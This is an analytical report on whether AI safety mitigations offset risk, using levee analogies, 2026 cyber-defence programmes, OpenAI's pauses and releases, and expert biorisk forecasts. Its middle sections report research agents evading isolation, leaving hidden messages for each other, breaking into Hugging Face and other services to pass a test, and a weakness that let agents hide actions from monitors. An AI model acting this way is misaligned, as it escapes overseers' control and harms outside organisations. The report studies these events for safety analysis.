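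AI companies also compete with each other, which ordinary drivers mostly don't. Formula One drivers also compete, and *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* found that from 1963 to 1973 they became more reckless as their cars became safer, enough to leave the estimated number of casualties unchanged. The estimated response was larger when the study considered only changes in the chance of dying once an accident had happened, which is what mitigation changes. This evidence covers one sport over eleven years, but it fits the race models better than the seat-belt results do.

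A racing driver who takes a corner too fast may die, whereas an AI company keeps much of the profit from a risky release while most of the harm falls on other people. Measures that protect the company therefore deserve more suspicion than measures that protect the public, as in the models of developers' choices. Car insurance covers some of the driver's costs after a crash but doesn't make the crash less dangerous. Doleac and Mukherjee cite a 2004 study by Cohen and Dehejia in which car insurance caused a large increase in traffic deaths. By analogy, a government promise to pay damages owed by AI companies would be a worse idea than a stockpile of antivirals.

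The analogy with seat belts is weakest when a safeguard is a condition of release. Most people would drive to work without a seat belt, but a company might not release an AI model until it had finished a safeguard, as in Dai's argument about visible problems. The safeguard would then affect whether the company releases the model at all, which we can't predict from a study of small changes in driving. The companies' own release decisions are better evidence.

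The naloxone dispute also suggests how mitigation could prolong danger without making anyone more reckless, since some of the drug users who survive keep using drugs. In Cappelen and colleagues' Crucial Scenario, AI development likewise continues as before after an attack on a city fails. Evidence that developers don't become more careless would not be enough to refute that argument. One would also need to know whether developers or their governments would have stopped AI development after a worse accident.

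### Building behind a levee

Flood defences can raise total losses even when everybody behaves sensibly. A levee, an embankment beside a river, stops ordinary floods. The land behind it becomes safer, so more people build there, and a flood high enough to overtop the levee then destroys more than it would have if the levee had not been built. Geographers call this the levee effect.

The following figures are invented. A river has a small flood once every 10 years on average and a large one once every 200. On a plain with 1,000 homes, a small flood does $20 million of damage and a large one does $300 million. A levee stops every small flood but no large ones. Damage from a large flood is proportional to the number of homes.

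| Situation | Expected annual loss from small floods | From large floods | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No levee, 1,000 homes | $2 million | $1.5 million | $3.5 million |
| Levee, 1,000 homes | 0 | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Levee, 2,000 homes | 0 | $3 million | $3 million |
| Levee, 5,000 homes | 0 | $7.5 million | $7.5 million |

New building offsets part of the levee's benefit at 2,000 homes and all of it at about 2,330. At 5,000 homes, the total expected loss is more than twice what it was before the levee. Each household is still safer than the original residents were, with an expected annual loss of $1,500 instead of $3,500. The new residents also gain homes they presumably wanted, and some would otherwise have built in another place that floods. The amount of building a levee attracts varies widely with land prices and planning rules, so estimating the offset requires local evidence.

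The levee is a closer analogy than the seat belt to the argument about a final catastrophe, for two reasons. First, if drivers respond to seat belts by speeding, the additional deaths start immediately and governments can count them. Behind a levee, recorded damage falls while the possible loss grows. In the example, there is about a 78% chance of no large flood in the first 50 years, and until one comes, the levee looks like a complete success. Second, each new home behind the levee adds to the damage from the next large flood, whereas the number of people wearing seat belts doesn't make any single crash much worse.

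Ordinary mitigation for AI could work the same way. Antivirals and software patches would contain the smaller accidents, and the good record would encourage companies to build more powerful systems and everyone else to depend on them. A failure too large for those defences would then do far more damage than it would have done earlier.

The comparison with levees understates the danger in some respects. A levee doesn't make the rain heavier, but further AI development could both expose more people to a failure and make that failure more severe. Engineers can also use records of past floods to estimate how often a river will overtop its banks, but there are no such records for estimating the frequency of existential catastrophes.

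People raise a similar worry about solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space. If it weakened support for cutting emissions, greenhouse gases would keep building up while the cooling masked their effect, and temperatures would rise quickly if the cooling ever stopped. Experiments can test whether people who learn about geoengineering become less willing to support emission cuts. They can't show what governments would do, just as a survey about AI safety wouldn't show how a company makes release decisions.

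A town can build the levee to protect its residents and also keep the number of homes on the plain at 1,000, so that the protection doesn't lead to more building. The limit on homes would work like the speed limit in the one-developer model.

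## Cyber defence, accidents and release decisions at AI developers in 2026

The levee example raises the question of whether AI companies build more powerful systems once some protection is in place. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave defenders early access to models that are unusually good at finding security flaws. Both also reported that their test systems had got into other organisations' platforms, and OpenAI repeatedly had to decide whether to pause, restart or release. Like case reports in medicine, these events can show that something happens, but we cannot compare them with what would have happened if the companies had chosen differently. Most of the facts also come from the companies themselves.

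### Early access for defenders

On 7 April, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing with eleven other organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. The project aims to use Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model, to repair important software before attackers have a similar model. According to Anthropic (2026), such models can surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Toner recommends using an adaptation buffer in this way, and Anthropic lengthened the buffer by not releasing the model.

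By 22 May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which runs network services for websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. The model also helped a bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal took over a customer's email account.

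Mozilla had the clearest success. It found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Anthropic model. Mozilla owns the code, employs engineers to repair it and can send the repairs straight to users.

OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak. One of its tools, Codex Security, scans companies' code for flaws. Between March and the publication of OpenAI's *Daybreak*, it scanned more than 30,000 codebases, and human reviewers marked over 70,000 findings as fixed. That total is hard to compare with Anthropic's because it isn't limited to serious flaws, and a reviewer's mark is weaker evidence than an outside test of the repair.

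In November, OpenAI gave a small group of vetted customers GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit flaws. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 unknown Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla classified as high severity. Some of these may have been in new code, but the number suggests that the spring search missed many flaws that a better tool could find. GPT-6 Cyber also helped develop working attacks on 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that many servers use. Of these vulnerabilities, 588 were previously unknown.

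### Repairs lag behind discovery

Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers, and published unusually detailed figures on what happened to the results.

| Stage reached by 22 May | High- or critical-severity vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| The model reported a likely flaw | 6,202 |
| People checked the report | 1,752 |
| They confirmed a real flaw | 1,587 |
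| They agreed that it was high or critical | 1,094 |
| Anthropic told the maintainers | 530 |
| The maintainers repaired it | 75 |

Six independent security firms did most of the checking, and Anthropic did the rest. About nine in ten of the checked reports described real problems. The figure of 530 is an estimate because Anthropic sent some reports directly to maintainers who had asked for them, with severity rated only by the model.

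Maintainers had repaired 75, or about 14%, of the serious flaws they knew about. If the unchecked reports were as accurate as the checked ones, the scan had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws, and the repairs covered about 2% of them. This was still progress since the April launch, when, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, 99% of the thousands of serious flaws the model had found in popular software needed attention.

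Anthropic gives three reasons for the low number of repaired flaws. Maintainers usually have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and much of that time remained. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic probably missed a few fixes. More worryingly, maintainers already had too much to do, partly because people were sending them poor AI-written reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

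Serious flaws took two weeks to repair on average. If that average covers only flaws already repaired, it may rise as maintainers get to the harder ones.

Companies repaired their own code faster than open-source projects did. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers used another of its tools to repair more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic says the difference is largely because open-source repairs usually need an unpaid maintainer and coordination with whoever reported the flaw.

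Suppose volunteers can repair 10 serious flaws a week and receive 50 reports a week. After ten weeks, they have repaired 100 flaws and know about another 400. Doubling the number of reports would add hardly any protection, because the volunteers would still repair only 10 flaws a week. Doubling the repairs would protect people from twice as many flaws. This is close to what Cappelen and colleagues call bottlenecking, although here the volunteers limit the speed of protection more than its reliability.

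Both companies changed their programmes accordingly. OpenAI expanded Daybreak to cover repairs and acknowledged that vulnerability reports "on their own, do not protect anyone", according to ITPro's *OpenAI expands 'Daybreak' cyber program*. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes a gradual move from finding flaws towards disclosing them, fixing them and getting the fixes to users.

A finished repair can also fail to reach users. In February, the developers of Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool, fixed a flaw in its source code but didn't release a new version. Nobody knew then that the flaw was a security risk. OpenAI found it in the autumn while testing its own defences, according to the Reuters story *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026). By then, systems that used Brotli had remained exposed for more than half a year after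 the repair.

### Attack skills over the same months

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests AI models' cyberattack skills on simulated networks where a model has to complete many steps in a row. According to Anthropic, the institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to solve both of its simulations from start to finish.

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed a 32-step simulation called The Last Ones in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. This suggests a large improvement, but with only ten attempts per model, a gap at least this large would appear about 7% of the time even if the two models were equally good.

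Comparing repairs with attack skills can't show whether defenders or attackers are winning. That would require knowing how many damaging attacks happened and how many would have happened without the programmes, and the companies publish neither figure. The count of repaired flaws is an indirect measure, like the measurements of virus in the PANORAMIC trial, which improved although hospital stays didn't. Fewer flaws can reasonably be expected to lead to fewer break-ins, although attackers need only one of the flaws that remain.

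The defenders' lead may also be short. In May, Anthropic expected many other companies to have equally capable models soon. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a "growing defense gap", which OpenAI tried to close in August by giving more security firms access to its models. OpenAI has also promised $1 billion in subsidised access to Daybreak. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may help defenders more than attackers, and urges governments to pay for overdue work such as maintaining old software and strengthening access controls.

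On this evidence, ordinary mitigation in cyber security works where one organisation controls the code, the engineers and the updates, but works much more slowly where protection depends on volunteers. Society can recover from all these flaws, so the programmes do not test protection against a catastrophe from which it could not recover.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, the attackers were OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes several research models that the company began training in May and June and never meant to release. AI agents, copies of a model that carry out tasks autonomously, were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They found ways around both restrictions and began leaving messages for each other on an internal service.

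An internal team noticed some of this in late May. On 4 July, the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI's security staff closed one route, removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the service. The leaders who handled the outage didn't know that the agents were leaving each other messages, and cyber-security tests resumed. By 8 July, the agents were communicating again through the rebuilt service.

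Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while looking for a way to pass a difficult test. They obtained limited private data, but none of their work improved their scores. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't connect it to its own agents until 20 July. OpenAI's agents had also hacked four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

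Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so this was misalignment rather than misuse. The case also differed greatly from Bostrom's superintelligent machine, since the agents' goal was only to pass a test. OpenAI had run the test with fewer safeguards than its public products have, to measure what the models could do. It later concluded from tests that its public safeguards at the time would have prevented the break-in.

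Outsiders have checked this incident more thoroughly than most. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, after working at OpenAI's offices on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. But they had only six days at the offices to examine two months of events, and they depended on OpenAI for access.

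### Pauses, restarts and releases

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already had a rule for such situations. Under it, OpenAI doesn't release a model whose abilities reach a level called High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risks. At the next level, Critical, safeguards must also reduce the risks during development. In cyber security, Critical means roughly that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

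| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did or disclosed |
|---|---|
| 7 August | It can't rule out that a forthcoming model, Astra, has reached Critical, and pauses work on Astra that doesn't meet stricter controls |
| 18 August | It has paused part of its training for two weeks, and its largest planned run is still on hold |
| 28 August | It restarts the large run |
| 1 September | It rates Astra as Critical |
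| 3 September | It releases GPT-6 Astra, with limits on the most advanced cyber functions |
| 20 September | A research model gets around a network restriction, and OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models |
| Late September | It holds back GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 1 October | It resumes training |
| 17 November | It releases GPT-6.2 Astra |

The August pause covered only reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, and only for the latest models that OpenAI intended to release. Smaller training runs and tests continued. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI still reports that the new precautions brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimates that monitoring a model takes about 20% as much computing power as running it.

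OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted the large run after putting new safety and security requirements in place. It based the release of Astra on safeguards that it believed "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The share of these requests that got through was therefore about four fifths lower for Astra.

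That is a large improvement but not a strong barrier by itself. An attacker who made ten independent attempts, each with an 8.5% chance of success, would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI also uses classifiers, monitors suspicious accounts more closely and limits who can use the advanced functions.

In another test, which resembled the situation before the July break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack surrounding systems in 56% of trials, and Astra never did. This is encouraging evidence about that behaviour, but OpenAI designed the test after the incident and trained Astra with such behaviour in mind.

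Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the restrictions would also stop some agencies and businesses from using Astra to repair their systems. Safeguards that limit misuse can therefore slow ordinary mitigation, unless the company can reliably tell defenders from attackers.

### The second pause and the model OpenAI held back

On 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted, a research model in training used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Either the new controls didn't cover that work or they failed. OpenAI contained the incident and stopped training and testing its most capable models.

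OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's settings, and used them to reach the internet. OpenAI made repairs, cut the training systems off from the live internet and resumed training after an 11-day pause. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company reported no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit.

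OpenAI published its account of the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks later, so outsiders couldn't use it to judge the decision beforehand. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research had reported several weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but BNN Bloomberg notes that the two organisations hadn't verified this.

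In late September, OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short of the company's standards for "staying within scope and authorization" and for telling users what it had done. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months later. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes heated competition for business customers and notes that the release came days before Anthropic's stock-market debut. Holding back GPT-6.1 delayed an improved product but didn't stop OpenAI from developing the next one.

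Anthropic also slowed down in 2026, delaying the first stage of training for new models by six weeks. It told TechCrunch that the decision was unrelated to any safety incidents, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). If so, the delay is evidence that a company can slow down without an accident, but it doesn't show how accidents affect such decisions.

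### Whether safeguards were the condition for going ahead

The release decisions of 2026 give some support to Dai's view that safety problems delay releases, which his critics doubted. The last column of the table is a judgment about what would probably have happened, not something the companies disclosed.

| Decision | Stated condition | Probable course without the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic keeps Mythos Preview from the public | Far stronger safeguards against misuse | A longer period of restricted access |
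| OpenAI restarts its large run on 28 August | New requirements for the training systems | A longer wait, or a restart under weaker controls |
| OpenAI releases Astra | Safeguards against misuse and unauthorised actions | A later release, or one with fewer functions |
| OpenAI resumes training on 1 October | Repairs, isolation from the internet, and better monitoring and shutdown systems | A longer pause |
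| OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra | A model that reliably stays within its permissions | An earlier release of a less reliable model, if OpenAI had no such standard |

Most of these conditions concern prevention, such as refusals and restricted access. A few concern mitigation inside the company, such as monitors that stop an agent once it misbehaves. None requires other people to repair their software first. Glasswing's partners might fix thousands of flaws, but Anthropic named its own safeguards as the condition for public release. An antiviral stockpile would presumably have even less bearing on a company's release decisions.

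The separation isn't complete, because a defence programme can also be a way to release a model. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber as Critical and still sold access to selected Daybreak customers. Without a vetted group of defenders, it might have kept the model inside the company. That access helps people find flaws, but it also brings in revenue and gives more people a powerful attack tool.

Whether safeguards speed up or slow down a release depends on what the company would do without them. Suppose, hypothetically, that preparing safeguards takes two months, and that without them there is a 30% chance the company holds the model back for a year and a 70% chance it releases the model immediately. The average delay without safeguards is then 3.6 months, so preparing them brings the release forward by 1.6 months on average. If the chance of holding the model back is 10%, the average delay without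 safeguards is 1.2 months, so preparing them delays the release by 0.8 months on average. At a chance of one in six, the average delay is two months with or without safeguards.

Nobody knows the real chance for any AI company. OpenAI accepted costly delays in August and September 2026 while rivals continued to compete, which suggests that its chance wasn't negligible. But a company can change its own rules. OpenAI's leaders can reject the recommendations of the internal group that oversees the framework, and in August the company was already rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

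Most of the evidence also comes from OpenAI, partly because it published so much about its accidents. A developer that had similar accidents and did not disclose them would look more careful than OpenAI. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, so the incidents described here are a small part of its record.

### Small accidents and bans

Cappelen and colleagues predict that small accidents won't persuade people to ban AI development. So far, the events of 2026 fit that prediction. The break-in at Hugging Face led to weeks of delay, and OpenAI then released several more powerful models.

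The incident had only one of the three features that these philosophers think make a ban more likely. Its cause was unusually clear, because OpenAI and outside investigators both published reports that identified AI agents as the attackers. But the harm was small, since nobody died and the agents got little private data, and OpenAI could promise repairs.

This is a weak test of the prediction, because people with very different views about AI would also have expected no ban after an accident of this size. It counts slightly against the hope that a near-accident would be enough to prompt a ban. The public reaction might be very different if agents shut down hospitals.

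The accident did have effects outside the company. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleged that the break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has tested that claim yet. If the state won and OpenAI had to pay a large sum, accidents would become more expensive for the company. Tan thinks this kind of change in payoffs is necessary to slow a race.

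OpenAI also agreed to let four outside organisations, including METR, study its models and safeguards from within the company, and linked this to its commitments under the White House accord. METR's work will cover OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Outside assessors could make accident reports more trustworthy and find problems sooner, but being able to report a problem doesn't give them the authority to stop the run. The accord doesn't limit speed either, as Gan pointed out.

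Some of the investigators were more pessimistic. One of them wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the break-in was a major warning shot and might be the last one people get. If so, supporters of accident leveraging may not get a better opportunity.

### Repairing the fault and continuing

Cappelen and colleagues also predict that a company will promise to fix whatever caused an accident and then carry on. The best example is OpenAI's response to the outage in early July. Security staff repaired the failed service, tests resumed, and by 8 July agents were misusing the repaired service. The repair addressed the outage but did not change the agents' tendency to get around restrictions.

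The September response followed the same sequence of finding flaws, repairing them and resuming, although OpenAI searched much harder for flaws that hadn't yet caused an accident. This is how engineers normally make systems safer, and it may well have prevented further break-ins. But researchers told Axios that better security controls alone wouldn't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026).

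OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, an organised argument with evidence that a system is safe enough, as in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI concedes that such arguments are hard to make rigorous for AI because new abilities appear at each level.

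*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that by November OpenAI required every research job in which a model acts as an agent to be linked to an approved safety case. OpenAI had also built a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. This system mitigates harm rather than preventing it, and it depends on a monitor noticing the problem. In July, the agents had been active for weeks before anybody understood what they were doing.

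OpenAI acknowledges that these measures slow its releases, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. If OpenAI keeps them, the accidents will have had a lasting effect on its speed, a possibility the Crucial Scenario leaves out. An attack much smaller than the one in that scenario changed how a leading company trains its models, but did not stop it from training more powerful ones.

On 30 November, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, with proof of adequate safeguards required before anyone crosses each limit. Its leaders wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future (quoted in Anews, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). They cited the competitive disadvantage caused by the September pause as a reason for common rules, since a company that pauses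 alone may lose ground to its rivals.

These limits would make safeguards the explicit condition for building more powerful AI. That is their strength, but it would also worry Dai. The first limit would depend on whether people can reliably monitor a model, so a company that solved this visible problem could continue even if hidden problems remained. Without the limits, however, companies may continue without solving either kind of problem.

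The proposal also leaves open how to enforce the limits and what role governments would have, according to InfoCom. OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that laboratories would have trouble comparing their scores and that the measure misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The scores OpenAI has published come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

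## Expert forecasts of what safeguards achieve

Nobody can count the AI-assisted epidemics that safeguards have prevented, so researchers have asked biologists, security specialists and experienced forecasters to estimate the risk with and without safeguards. Their answers are informed guesses, but they provide numerical estimates for a question that trials and company records can't settle.

### The risk of an epidemic with and without safeguards

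The most direct estimates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. Participants estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then revised their estimates under various assumptions about what AI could do and which safeguards were in place.

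| Assumption | Median expert's probability for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and DNA orders | 0.4% |

The last row combines several safeguards. Developers have to keep the weights of the most capable models private and protect them against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's restrictions. Major economies also require companies that make synthetic DNA and similar material to screen their customers and orders.

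The experts judged the safeguards only in the influenza scenarios, so the fall to 0.4% is from 1.25%, not 1.5%. On these medians, the safeguards together remove about two thirds of the total risk and nine tenths of the risk that AI adds. Since each of these epidemics kills at least 100,000 people, the reduction means at least 850 fewer expected deaths a year.

All of these safeguards are preventive, so the survey doesn't test mitigation such as an antiviral. A question with a threshold of 100,000 deaths would also measure an antiviral's value poorly. A drug that cut the toll from 150,000 to 60,000 would bring the epidemic below the threshold, while one that cut it from 5 million to 1 million would save far more people without changing the forecast.

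The safeguards may not account for all of the fall in the forecast, either. If every major economy passed a law on DNA screening, that would suggest governments were taking biological risk seriously, and they would probably be preparing in other ways too. An expert who imagines such a world may give a lower forecast partly because of those other preparations.

### Whether the assumptions have come true

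AI had met the first condition by April 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 matched a group of top virologists on the troubleshooting test. Most participants had expected this after 2030. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, o3 scored 43.8%, while expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. The institute thinks AI has probably also met another of its conditions, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

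The influenza condition is much more demanding, and there is no good evidence that AI has met it. Few novices using AI completed the core tasks in the trial by Hong and colleagues, though the models were from mid-2025.

The safeguards are also incomplete. In spring 2026, screening of DNA orders was still voluntary in the United States, and NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, welcomed a bill to make it compulsory. NTI also reports that screening often compares an order with a list of known dangerous sequences, and that AI design tools may soon produce harmful sequences that don't resemble anything on the list. A law that makes screening compulsory might not fix this weakness.

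Safeguards on AI models are also uneven. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* predicts that some developers will publish language models with no safeguards at all, and reports that only 3% of specialised biological design tools had any in 2025. The 0.4% forecast therefore assumes a level of protection that governments and developers have not yet provided.

### What forecasters got wrong

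If the experts' conditional forecasts were right, forecasters who knew about o3's test result should have put the annual risk near 1.5%. But in the institute's next survey, which began after August 2025, the median forecast was again 0.3%. That survey, reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* by Parry, Williams and colleagues, asked 77 people about a similar outbreak in 2028. The median was no higher even though the question was slightly broader and also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage.

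These were different groups of people, so the comparison isn't exact. A forecaster might also reasonably think that o3's safeguards, or the difficulty of laboratory work, kept a high test score from mattering much. But the result is a reason to be careful with conditional forecasts, because people may say that a test score would alarm them and then, once a model achieves it, decide that the test was less important than they had thought.

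The 77 forecasters also predicted the result of the novice trial before it was known. They were 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters, who have a strong record in forecasting tournaments.

| Median forecast of the share completing all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
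| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Most forecasters expected AI to help far more than it did. Virologists made the least accurate forecasts, perhaps because people who find a task easy underestimate how hard it is for beginners, although the groups were too small for firm conclusions.

AI did well on a written virology test sooner than forecasters expected, but it helped people in the laboratory less than they expected. Shifting every estimate in the same direction wouldn't correct both errors. The hardest step seems to be working out what people can do with an AI system's knowledge, and every forecast of AI-enabled epidemics depends on it.

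After learning the trial's result, 65 of the forecasters answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They expected novices with AI to do only a little better in later trials, with 7% succeeding in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Forecasters badly misjudged the date of the virology result, so the 2030 figure in particular could be much too low.

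The forecasters' answers about hypothetical trials give more reason to trust the method. If half of the novices with AI succeeded, the median forecaster would put the outbreak risk at 1.3%. The earlier group gave almost the same figure, 1.25%, for a world in which AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza. The two groups judged different tasks, and both could be wrong, but their agreement suggests that the estimates aren't arbitrary.

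The forecasters also disagreed more widely than the medians suggest. In the first round, a quarter of the 77 forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or less, and a quarter put it at 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high. The range narrowed considerably in the second round, perhaps partly because participants had seen one another's forecasts, which can produce agreement without making anyone more accurate.

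### Which measures experts favour

The epidemic survey tested one package of safeguards, but Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts about 27 separate measures that AI developers could take. The experts said whether they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Their survey dates from the time of GPT-4o and is now mainly useful as history.

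| Measure | Experts who agreed it would be effective, from the lowest to the highest of the four risks |
|---|---|
| Reporting accidents and near misses, and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Assessing risks before release | 70–86% |
| Independent audits before release | 62–87% |
| Filtering dangerous requests and answers | 51–84% |
| Halting work when a model crosses a limit set by a third party | 51–78% |

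The measure in the last row comes closest to limiting development. It had majority support for every risk, and 97% of the experts thought it technically feasible, but it was less popular than reporting and audits. Incident reports would also provide the evidence that supporters of accident leveraging need, especially if the reports covered near misses.

These percentages show how many experts think a measure works, not how much they think it helps. A measure that every expert expects to reduce a risk by 1% would score 100%, while one that half of them expect to eliminate the risk would score 50%. The experts rated measures for all four risks, so specialists in discrimination also rated measures against biological weapons.

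Uuk and colleagues told participants to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it. This simplifies the question but leaves out many of the ways safeguards fail. Some experts raised such problems in their comments, warning that companies assessing their own models have an interest in releasing them and that auditors lack standard methods.

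Only a quarter of the people invited took part, and just 8% of participants worked in industry, so the survey may overstate support for restrictions among experts as a whole. It also gives little information about ordinary mitigation outside AI companies. A company can practise its emergency response, which was one of the 27 measures, but only governments and health services can stockpile antivirals for a whole population.

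### Safeguards and the speed of development

Neither the Forecasting Research Institute's estimate of 0.4% nor the ratings by Uuk and colleagues measure whether safeguards speed up AI development. The Institute told participants to assume that AI had already reached a given ability, so its estimate leaves out any effect of the safeguards on how soon AI reaches it. Uuk and colleagues asked participants to rate how well measures would reduce risks from existing kinds of models.

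The epidemic forecasts can still show how large such an effect would have to be to cancel the benefit of safeguards. Suppose that without safeguards, AI would enable half of non-experts to make influenza three years from now, and that safeguards bring this forward to today by making AI more attractive to investors. Suppose also that the experts' figures for 2028 apply to every year. Over ten years, the chance of at least one large epidemic is then about 9% without safeguards (three years at 0.3% and seven at 1.25%) and about 4% with them (ten years at 0.4%).

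The benefit of the safeguards far outweighs the harm of earlier arrival because the safeguards remove almost all of the danger. Each year of earlier arrival adds 0.1 percentage points of risk, while each year of protection after the ability would have arrived anyway removes 0.85 points. One year of protection would therefore offset about eight years of earlier arrival.

On these figures, faster development is a weak objection to safeguards if human-caused epidemics are the only concern. Cappelen and colleagues object that faster development would also bring other things sooner. If these included systems that could take control from people, the safeguards might do little against them, and the epidemic forecasts would not account for that harm.

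### Forecasts of catastrophe and extinction

The best-known forecasts of existential risk come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, estimated the risk of various disasters by 2100. The organizers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people being left.

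| Median probability by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% | 5.6 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% | 2.2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 6 |

Both groups thought a catastrophe was several times as likely as extinction. For AI, superforecasters thought it was about six times as likely, and experts about four times. Killing everyone is much harder than killing a tenth of humanity, so one might expect a larger gap. *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, suggests that participants rated AI as the most likely cause of extinction because it can deliberately hunt down survivors.

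Experts and superforecasters disagreed proportionally more about extinction than about catastrophe, which affects estimates of how much a safeguard is worth. If a measure halved the risk of extinction from AI, the experts' figures would imply about 120 million fewer expected deaths in a population of 8 billion, and the superforecasters' about 15 million. Either number would justify a great deal of effort, but a government might accept a much longer pause in AI development to prevent 120 million expected deaths than to prevent 15 million.

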